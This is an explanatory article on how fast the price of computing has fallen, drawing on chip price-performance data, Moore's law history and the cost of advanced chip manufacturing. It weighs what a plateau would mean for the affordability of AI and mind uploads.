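# If computing stops getting cheaper: price trends, manufacturing limits, and when AI and uploads become affordable

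## What does it mean for computing to get cheaper?

The price of computing is what it costs to have a machine do a given amount of arithmetic. For decades it has fallen by a roughly steady percentage each year, which compounds into an enormous drop. Many forecasts of advanced AI and of mind uploading (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer) assume the decline will continue. It may not, because chips have become very hard to improve and the factories that make them cost more with each generation. The effects of a halt would depend a good deal on which price stopped falling, because "the price of compute" can refer to several prices that do not move together.

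### Operations, chips and models

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed as the number of these operations it performs each second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Most AI runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). An accelerator needs memory to hold the numbers it works on. A computer's ordinary working memory is DRAM. Accelerators use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside the chip so that data reaches it faster.

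A fab is a factory that makes chips. It makes them on wafers, silicon discs that each carry many chips, so manufacturers price their work by the wafer. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named for a size, such as 3nm or 2nm, that no longer matches any part of the chip.

Training creates a model by adjusting it on data, and inference is running the finished model. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would create a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. An upload would need computation for as long as it ran, so its running costs would resemble those of continuous inference.

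### Four prices

A chip's price-performance is its speed divided by its price, or the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an H100, the Nvidia accelerator that is the usual yardstick, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Epoch's figures imply that an H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so a dollar bought about 38 billion FLOP/s in 2025, though real workloads run below the peak. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* tracks a similar ratio. Price-performance counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or the building.

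Many users rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. If a $26,000 chip ran without pause for four years, its purchase price would come to about 74 cents an hour. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The difference covers the rest of the server, the power, the idle hours and the owner's profit, which rises when chips are scarce. In the month to early September 2026, the H100's rent rose 22%, from $2.69 to $3.28, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was reporting a glut. The speed of the chip, by then four years old, had not changed over these months, so although rents are what a small company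 actually pays, they are a poor gauge of technical progress over a year or two.

People who use a language model over the internet usually pay per million tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes, a fifth less than the version before it cost. A faster mode costs twice as much per token. The price of a token depends on the hardware, the amount of arithmetic the model needs for each token, how quickly the customer wants the answer and the provider's margin.

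Customers want finished work, though, and the price of a finished task can differ widely between models with identical token prices. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports how both models did on the firm's set of tasks. Each cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and they earned the same score. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, largely because Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task while Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000.

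The two prices can even move in opposite directions. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it cut the charge for re-reading stored input by 75% and left its other token prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost of a task still rose by 20%, since the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. The new model also scored higher, so buyers were paying more for better work. Measuring whether AI has become cheaper therefore requires holding quality constant. The fixed-capability price does this: it is the price of getting a task done at a set level of quality, whichever model does it.

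### Moore's law is about something else

Moore's law, the best-known statement about progress in chips, concerns the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny electronic switches from which engineers build digital circuits. It began as an argument about cost. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. Past a certain point, however, too many chips come out defective, and the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965, and it had been doubling every year.

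Moore expected the number of components on a chip to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He also expected each component to cost a tenth as much to make in 1970 as in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the trend was a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964.

Ten years later the doubling had held, and Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed what had produced it. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, started from the roughly 65,000-fold increase that annual doubling implies for the years since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together give 640 and leave a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore attributed the rest to "cleverness" in the design of circuits and devices, mostly ways of packing components together with less wasted space. Because there was only so much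 wasted space to remove, Moore thought this could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, or 41% a year.

A simple breakdown relates transistor counts to what a dollar buys:

price-performance = (transistors per chip ÷ price of the chip) × operations per second per transistor

Moore's law in its popular form covers only the number of transistors per chip. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law adds the words "with minimal rise in cost". This condition matters because if each new chip has twice the transistors but costs twice as much, the count keeps doubling while a dollar buys no more transistors than before.

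Price-performance can also improve faster than the transistor count grows. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance, and so about 37 times as much per dollar. Doubling every two years for nine years would have multiplied the transistor count by only 23. Much of the remaining gain came from circuits specialised for AI arithmetic, which get more useful operations out of each transistor.

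Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. But some of the TPU's lead comes from accounting, because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's relatively high margin. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper for a while by reducing margins, even if manufacturing stopped improving, but only until margins reached zero.

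### Quantity and unit price

How much computing the world has depends on how much money people spend as well as on what a dollar buys:

computation available = spending × price-performance

An Anthropic and Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing, nearly twice the price of the bare chip, because the total also covers everything around the chip. A second site at the same unit price would double the amount of computing without making it cheaper.

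Something like this happened across the whole industry in 2023 and early 2024, when price-performance rose by only 6% a year. Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures add up to $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $26.9 billion in the second quarter of 2024, in constant dollars. Buyers got more than seven times as much new computing power per quarter, nearly all of it by spending more. Total computing power can therefore grow very fast during a plateau, when price-performance stops improving.

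A plateau in price does make growth more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, spending has to grow by about 68% a year to sustain that growth (1.68 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). On a plateau, spending would have to grow by the full factor of 2.5 every year. A single company can exceed even that for a time. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The quantity of computing can keep growing this way for as long as investors are willing to pay, but not indefinitely, because the bill would eventually outgrow any company's or country's income.

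For anyone who wants a particular job done, a different relation matters:

cost of a task = computation needed × price of computation

Suppose a task takes 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 at its peak speed would need 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours, and at $2.74 an hour the task would cost about $7.60. Halving the rent would cut the cost to $3.80, and so would a program that needed half as many operations on the same hardware. The second kind of improvement is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and it has lately reduced costs more than the first. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Hardware that improves by 50% a year can account for only a small part of that fall.

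### Four scenarios, and a fifth

If price-performance grows at a rate g per year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1+g) years, and after n years a dollar buys (1+g)ⁿ times as much computing speed. The table applies these formulas to four growth rates.

| Yearly improvement in price-performance | Doubling time | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years | Price in 20 years of computing that costs $1,000 today |
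|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.7 years | about 54 times | about 2,900 times | $0.34 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 14 times | about 190 times | $5.26 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | about 2.6 times | about 6.7 times | $149 |
| 0% (plateau) | never | 1 time | 1 time | $1,000 |

The top rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. Epoch multiplies each chip's operations by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Three years is a short record, and most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which over ten years means a gain of between about 22 and 159 times. The 49% row assumes that recent conditions continue, which is a strong assumption over two decades. Moore's doubling every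 two years, if it applied to price-performance, would fall between the 49% and 30% rows.

All four rates are adjusted for inflation, so on a plateau the dollar price of a given amount of computing would still rise along with other prices.

Computing can also become more expensive in real terms, and how long the rise lasts matters more than its size. If the price of computation jumps by half and computation per dollar then resumes growing at 30% a year, the price returns to its old level after about a year and a half, and every later milestone is delayed by the same amount. If growth resumed at 10% a year, the delay would be a little over four years. If prices instead rose 10% a year for ten years, a dollar would buy only 39% of the computation it buys today.

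Rental figures can easily give a false impression of such a rise. The median advertised rent of the newest generation of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, but the mix of chips and providers changed, and an hour on a faster chip buys more operations. Posted prices can also be misleadingly low, because a customer may find nothing to rent at the posted price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that when the firm's analysts asked providers in 2026 for as few as 64 GPUs of the H100's generation, half had sold out.

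Forecasters of AI and uploads became interested in this curve because it seemed to let them predict when each would arrive. They estimated how much computation a mind needs and how much somebody would pay for it, then calculated the year when that much computation would fall to that price. Whether cheap hardware leads to the necessary software is disputed, but the predicted year depends heavily on the rate of improvement. If a machine is 1,000 times too expensive today, it becomes affordable in about 17 years if computing per dollar grows 49% a year, 26 years at 30%, and 72 years at 10%. If growth stops before then, cheaper hardware alone never makes the machine affordable.

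## How fast is the price of computing falling?

Published estimates of the yearly improvement in price-performance range from about 4% to 110%. They differ in the years they cover, the kind of chip, and what counts as an operation. For AI chips working on 16-bit numbers, recent data point to about 40% a year.

### Two centuries of cheaper arithmetic

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) has the longest record, covering the speeds and costs of 253 calculating devices, from clerks calculating by hand to the computers of 2006. Speed is measured relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Costs include buying and operating the machine. By this measure, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

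Almost all of the fall came after 1944, the year in which a statistical test places a break in the trend. Before then, calculating machines had improved by about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the economy as a whole. From 1945 to 1975, price-performance grew by 44% to 57% a year, depending on the decade. (Nordhaus reports logarithmic rates, which look smaller; these are the ordinary equivalents.) Growth dropped to 24% a year between 1975 and 1985, a slowdown that Nordhaus could not explain. It then rose to 110% a year from 1985 to 1995, before slowing to 84% a year from 1995 to 2006.

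The fast decline therefore began about fifteen years before the integrated circuit. It continued as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and finally to microprocessors. This history gives some reason to expect a successor to today's chips, but it doesn't guarantee that one will arrive in time to keep prices falling.

These rates are imprecise because they depend on the programs used to measure performance. Nordhaus compared two standard sets of test programs on the same 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 27% a year on one set and by 46% on the other.

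Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 for CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run most software). They found that the price of computation kept falling at its old pace until the mid-2010s and more slowly afterwards. The way chips improved had already changed. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionately less power (Dennard scaling), so manufacturers could raise a chip's clock speed without overheating it. When that ended, they put several processors, or cores, on each chip. From about 2005, chips' speed on a single task improved more slowly. The number of tasks a chip could finish in an hour kept growing at roughly the old rate for another decade, but programs that could not split their work among cores benefited less.

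Energy efficiency slowed earlier. Koomey (2010), an energy researcher, found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now known as Koomey's law. The trend line fitted the data closely (R² = 0.98). But Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* gives a doubling time of 2.6 years for the period after 2000 alone. At that rate, efficiency improves 14-fold in a decade, rather than 76-fold. The close fit over six decades had hidden the slowdown in the last one, and a long-term price trend can hide a recent slowdown in the same way.

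### Did processor prices stop falling?

In the early 2010s, official figures showed that processor prices had almost stopped falling. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for microprocessors fell by about half every year around 2000. From late 2011 to early 2015 it fell by 3% a year, and then the bureau stopped publishing it. Intel made most of these chips, so economists who doubted the index examined Intel's price lists.

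Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the halt was an artefact of the official method, which tracks the price of the same chip over time. This method works if manufacturers cut the prices of old chips when better ones arrive. Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about a fifth of those it launched after 2009. If a new chip is twice as fast as an old one and costs the same, and the old one's price never changes, buyers get twice as much for their money but the index does not change.

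Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how prices varied with speed on standard test programs, using only the prices from each chip's first year on sale. They found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% in the official index.

*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2020) also used Intel's lists but concluded that the slowdown was real. Flamm adjusted prices for many technical features, including clock speed, the number of cores, memory and power consumption. The adjusted prices fell by 50% a year from 2001 to 2004, 35% a year from 2006 to 2009 and only 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2014.

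Like Flamm, Byrne and colleagues found that prices fell much more slowly after 2004 when they adjusted for technical features. They attribute this slowdown to the features used. Clock speed had stopped rising, but Intel kept making chips faster in other ways, which a regression based on clock speed would miss. Flamm replies that a short list of features predicts test scores almost perfectly, and that features also affect what a chip costs to make, so leaving them out distorts the result. Flamm cites work by Sawyer and So, who reproduced the fast price decline but found that it shrank dramatically when they added technical features. Flamm also objects to using first-year prices, because Intel sells most units of a chip later.

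If prices fall by 42% a year, a dollar buys 72% more speed each year and price-performance doubles every 1.3 years. If they fall by 3.5% a year, doubling takes 19 years. Byrne and colleagues report that the list prices of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and that performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013 on a test that measures all of a chip's cores together. Combined, these figures imply that a dollar bought about 45% more speed each year, which is between the other two rates.

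Measured speed is the better way to judge how much speed a dollar buys, so the official figures, which show prices almost ceasing to fall, are probably wrong. The 42% figure is less certain, since it depends on chips in their first year. Flamm's retail data might have helped settle the matter, because they show what shoppers actually paid. Retail prices followed Intel's list prices in the same way before and after 2006, but the data end in 2010, just as the disputed years begin.

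### The record for AI chips

GPUs became useful for general computing only around 2006, so their record is shorter. In 2022, Epoch AI compiled data on 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit speed per dollar grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used in machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years. With so few chips, the difference could be due to chance, and Epoch suspected that researchers had spent more on better GPUs over time. For the GPUs with the most speed per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

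That study counted every model once, however few people bought it. The 2026 estimate from Epoch AI, which supplied the 49% in the table of scenarios, gives more weight to chips on which buyers spent more:

performance per dollar in a quarter = combined speed of all chips sold ÷ total spent on them

It covers 24 chips over the 12 quarters of 2023 through 2025. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations (operations times bits per number) per second at the start of that period and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end.

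Nearly all of this gain came in a single step. Epoch gives most chips one price for as long as they are sold, so the average changes mainly when buyers switch to a different chip. Nvidia's Blackwell generation accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024, 47% two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025. Price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year.

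The 49% comes from fitting a single trend line to a flat stretch followed by a steep one. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40%. Epoch's 90% interval, 36% to 66%, reflects how the twelve quarters scatter around the line. It does not account for the next generation of chips possibly bringing a smaller improvement or arriving late.

Export rules also affected the average. The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending at the end of 2024 but had disappeared from the figures a year later, which raised the average without any advance in technology.

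A longer series points to a lower rate than 49%. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centers from 2007 to 2025. Speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year and launch prices by 15%, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year. For 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar grew by 31% a year. The price comparisons leave out about a third of the GPUs because the researchers could not find reliable launch prices for them.

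The 41% figure leaves out two corrections that would roughly cancel. Adjusting the prices for inflation would raise the rate by a few points. The second correction is for a switch to shorter numbers. Nvidia's data-center GPUs had no circuits for 16-bit numbers before 2016, so the series uses 32-bit speeds for the older chips. The rate therefore includes one gain from the switch, equal to about 4% a year if spread over the whole period, and removing it would lower the rate.

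Estimates for 32-bit arithmetic agree well. Epoch's 2022 study found that the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by 33% a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 31%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite an estimate by Baily and colleagues that the cost of GPU computing fell by 24% a year, which means a dollar bought 32% more each year.

### How much comes from shorter numbers?

A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or round it to fit in 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers take less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the length halves. Rounding loses accuracy, though, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. AI models tolerate the lost accuracy better than most scientific calculations do, and chip designers have taken advantage of this.

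Changes in how speed is measured can greatly increase headline figures. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, part of a trend called Huang's law after the company's chief executive. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia compared the P100's 16-bit speed with the 4-bit speed of a Blackwell chip, the B200. The B200's figure also assumes sparsity, which means the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. Shorter numbers account for a factor of about four and sparsity for a factor of two, which leaves a gain of about 130. That gain doesn't account for the newer chip's higher price.

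The same check works for Nvidia's P100 and GB300. Epoch AI found that the GB300 has 200 times the performance of the P100 and 37 times the performance per dollar, and the latter is a gain of 49% a year over nine years. The table repeats the calculation in three ways, using Epoch's price ratio of 5.5 and speeds from Del Sozzo and colleagues for the P100 and the B300, which shares the GB300's Blackwell Ultra design. The B300's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed.

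| Way of counting speed (trillions per second) | P100, 2016 | B300, 2025 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in each chip's fastest format | 19 (16-bit) | 14,000 (4-bit) | 740 times | 134 times | 72% |
| The same operations, multiplied by their length in bits | 304 | 56,000 | 184 times | 33 times | 48% |
| 16-bit operations on both chips | 19 | 2,250 | 118 times | 22 times | 41% |

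Epoch's figures of 200 and 37 are close to the middle row, so they are evidently based on the 4-bit speed. Multiplying by the number of bits is supposed to cancel the advantage of shorter numbers, and for most chips it does. Blackwell Ultra is an exception because it does 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, rather than the usual two. Even after the correction, the chip therefore looks 1.56 times as fast as it would if measured by its 8-bit speed.

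This also affects Epoch's quarterly series, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending by the end of 2025. Dividing its performance by 1.56 and refitting the trend line lowers growth from 2023 to 2025 from 49% to about 40% a year, so most of the recent gain remains when the number format stays fixed. All of that remaining gain came from the move to Blackwell's first version, the GB200, which offered 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. The GB300 offered only about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which made it a worse buy than the GB200 for that kind of work.

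The extra speed lowers the cost of computing for anyone whose model runs well on 4-bit numbers, but the number of bits can be halved only twice more before a single bit is left. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings.

### Peak speeds and actual costs

All of these estimates use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Nvidia calculates its peak speeds using a clock speed that a chip can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Using peak speeds can distort the growth rate because real programs don't always reach the same fraction of the peak. That fraction depends on how quickly memory can supply the chip with data, and memory speed has improved much more slowly than peak speed.

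Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a dollar spent on Nvidia's data-center GPUs bought 9% more memory each year and 8% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and chip. At these rates, doubling takes eight or nine years. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data will therefore get cheaper far more slowly than one would expect from the 41%, unless programmers can make it move less data. Using shorter numbers does this, a second advantage that isn't measured by counting operations.

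The server, the building and the power supply roughly doubled the cost of computing at the New Carlisle data center, but they need not slow the fall in price by much, because the cost of power and cooling equipment depends largely on how many watts the chips draw. Among Nvidia's fastest GPUs of each year, 16-bit speed per watt grew by 55% a year, doubling every 1.6 years. That matches Koomey's original trend, although the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers again accounts for some of the growth. If the equipment around a chip costs the same per watt as before, its cost per operation falls at least as fast as the chip's.

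The prices buyers actually pay are hard to find out, because Nvidia seldom announces prices for its data-center chips and large customers negotiate. Epoch AI estimates a typical price for each chip from reported deals and executives' statements, so its estimates leave out later discounts and shortage premiums. Its series also ends before the price rises of 2026.

Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Without it, Epoch's 49% becomes 45%. Our World in Data explains that consumer prices suit such adjustments because they show what else the same money could have bought.

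### Which rate to use

The right rate depends mainly on what the computer has to do.

| Purpose | Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI work on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | about 40% | 2.1 years |
| AI work that can move to 4-bit numbers, 2023 to 2025 only | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Calculations on 32-bit numbers | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Work that needs more memory | 9% | 8 years |
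| Work that waits for data from memory | 8% | 9 years |
| 64-bit scientific work, on GPUs with few 64-bit circuits | 5% | 14 years |

The best way to forecast prices also depends on the time horizon. For a purchase in the next year or two, upcoming chip releases are a better guide than an average growth rate, because price-performance can stay flat for eighteen months and then double within a year. Over five to ten years these jumps average out, and 40% a year is a reasonable starting point for AI hardware if manufacturing keeps improving as it has. Over twenty years, small differences in the rate compound into large ones. Price-performance growth of 30% a year makes computing 190 times cheaper, while 40% makes it 840 times cheaper. A forecast that far ahead therefore needs a range of rates, including the possibility that growth stops.

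## Has chip manufacturing stopped making computing cheaper?

Manufacturing has largely stopped making computing cheaper. Until about 2012, each new generation of chip manufacturing made transistors much cheaper. Since then their cost has fallen slowly, and in the newest generation it may be rising. Performance per dollar has still grown by about 40% a year, because designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor and because making the silicon is a very small part of an AI chip's price.

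### How shrinking transistors lowered costs

A fab charges by the wafer, so the cost of a transistor depends on how many working ones come out of each wafer:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (chips per wafer × transistors per chip × yield)

For decades, each generation of chips shrank a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their previous size. Because 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each transistor took up half the area, and twice as many fitted on a wafer. The wafer cost only slightly more to process, so the cost per transistor nearly halved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks shows in *The End of Moore's Law* that over 25 doublings, the number of transistors on a chip grows 33 million times, while equipment has to become only about 5,800 times more precise.

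Yield matters most for large chips. If defects land on a wafer at random, averaging one per ten square centimetres, a chip of one square centimetre has a 90% chance of having none. A chip of eight square centimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100, has only a 45% chance, so its transistors cost twice as much. Designers recover some of the loss by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

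Dennard scaling, which let smaller transistors run faster without making chips hotter, added to the savings. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks to 0.7 of its size and its voltage falls by the same proportion, its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) also falls to 0.7, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, so it falls to about half (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4). The transistor also takes up about half the area, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before. A chip of the same size could therefore do 2.8 times as much arithmetic (2 × 1.4) using the same power.

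This ended around 2005, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor switches on only above a certain threshold voltage, and a lower threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. With the voltage fixed, packing transistors more tightly concentrates the heat, so clock speeds levelled off, and many chips now leave part of their circuitry idle at any moment to avoid overheating. After that, manufacturing could make computing cheaper mainly by making transistors cheaper.

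### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28nm?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's. Around the time it began mass production at its 28nm node, several people in the industry predicted that later nodes would not be cheaper. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a consultant's 2012 forecast that a logic gate, a small group of transistors, would cost more at 20nm than at 28nm. According to Design & Reuse's *Are 28nm Transistors the Cheapest...Forever?* (2013), one cause was that TSMC had to print the finest layers at 20nm in two passes instead of one.

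Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that costs had stopped falling at 28nm. Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion at an engineering conference in 2023, finding that costs had stayed flat from one generation to the next. Shah's figures show a small increase since 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

The evidence that costs have stopped falling is weaker than the number of people citing it suggests. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said in a talk reported by Cadence that all the graphs of rising costs came from one model by the consulting firm IBS. Manufacturers publish little about their costs, and Intel said at the time that its own were still falling on schedule. Or-Bach also sells an alternative to shrinking transistors. PhoneArena describes a possible cost increase at 2nm as the first at any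 major node, which would mean that costs had not risen at earlier ones.

Wafer prices and transistor counts allow a rough check. A 28nm wafer cost about $3,000 in 2014, according to TechSpot. A 5nm wafer costs about $15,000, five times as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. Nvidia's largest 28nm GPU had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. The H100, which TSMC makes at a version of its 5nm node, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or 7.4 times as many per square millimetre. If yields were similar, a transistor became about a third cheaper in a decade, or half as expensive after inflation. "Flat" is therefore a slight exaggeration, but the cost used to halve every two or three years.

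SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, has not become denser since the 5nm node, as Or-Bach notes. A chip that devotes much of its area to SRAM therefore gains less from each new node than the advertised density suggests.

### From 3nm to 2nm

TSMC began mass production at 2nm in late 2025, fitting about 15% more transistors into the same area than at 3nm. If yields are equal, the cost per transistor falls only if a 2nm wafer costs less than about 15% more than a 3nm wafer. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, and press reports disagree about them.

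| Reported 3nm wafer price | 2nm wafer price | Increase | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | $30,000 | 67% | up 45% |
| $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% | up 30% |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | 20% | up 4% |
| $27,000 | $30,000 | 11% | down 3% |

The first row uses figures from Overclock3D's *TSMC 2nm yields push past 90% as wafer costs reach $30,000*. The second row uses figures from Design & Reuse, which became the most widely repeated. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) compares them with a rival report that the price rose only 10–20%. A 10% increase would make transistors about 4% cheaper. The reports all put a 2nm wafer at about $30,000 but give different earlier prices for a 3nm wafer. Both prices also vary by customer.

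3nm wafers have since become more expensive, which changes the comparison with 2nm. The 15% increase expected in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) would raise the price of a $20,000 wafer to $23,000. Moving to 2nm would then raise the cost per transistor by 13% instead of 30%. Buyers don't benefit from this smaller gap, because it comes only from the higher price of 3nm.

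TSMC's accounts give indirect evidence about its production costs. In July 2026 the company's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that starting 2nm production would reduce gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points (LSEG, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In the following quarter, gross margin was 66.4% and 2nm brought in 8% of wafer revenue (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026). To lower the average that much with such a small share of sales, 2nm wafers must have earned a margin of only about 20–30%, compared with about 70% for TSMC's other products. So the high price of 2nm wafers seems to reflect high costs more than extra profit, at least for now. New production lines usually start with low output and poor yields, and their costs fall as both improve.

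A 2nm transistor also runs 10–15% faster than a 3nm one at the same power, or uses 25–30% less power at the same speed. Computing speed per dollar of silicon fell by 12–16% if the wafer price rose by 50%, but grew by 15–20% if the price rose by 10%. The two nodes entered mass production about three years apart, so manufacturing's contribution was between a loss of about 5% a year and a gain of about 6%, and even that gain is far below 40%.

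The next full step looks similar. TSMC plans to start volume production at 1.4nm in 2028, with close to 20% more density than 2nm. TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) gives an expected price of up to $45,000 per wafer, which would raise the cost per transistor by 25%. But Shilov's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports the same rumoured price for a different node, so the figure deserves little confidence. The density target is firmer because it comes from the company. It amounts to roughly 6 or 7% a year, compared with 41% for Moore's law at its usual pace.

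### Why wafers cost more

Manufacturers make a chip by printing dozens of patterned layers. For the finest layers, they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each extra EUV layer adds time on a very expensive machine. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, the first version of TSMC's 3nm process used so many EUV layers that it cost too much for the density it offered. More customers adopted the second version, which was less ambitious and cheaper because it needed far fewer EUV layers.

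ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, print finer lines in a single pass. They cost $300–400 million each, according to Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate*. They expose only half as much area at a time as earlier machines, so designers of big AI chips have to join two exposures. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that the company was working with ASML to make the machines more suitable in cost and maturity. TSMC expects to start using them in 2030.

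A fab that can process 50,000 2nm wafers a month costs about $28 billion, $8 billion more than an equivalent 3nm fab, according to an IBS estimate reported by TechSpot. If the fab runs at full capacity and its owner recovers the cost over five years, construction adds about $9,300 to the cost of each 2nm wafer, compared with $6,700 at 3nm. That difference of about $2,700 would explain most of a wafer price increase from $27,000 to $30,000, but only about a quarter of an increase from $20,000 to $30,000. New transistor designs also force manufacturers to replace more of their equipment. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that 60–70% of the machines could be reused at the last major transition and that the share is now collapsing.

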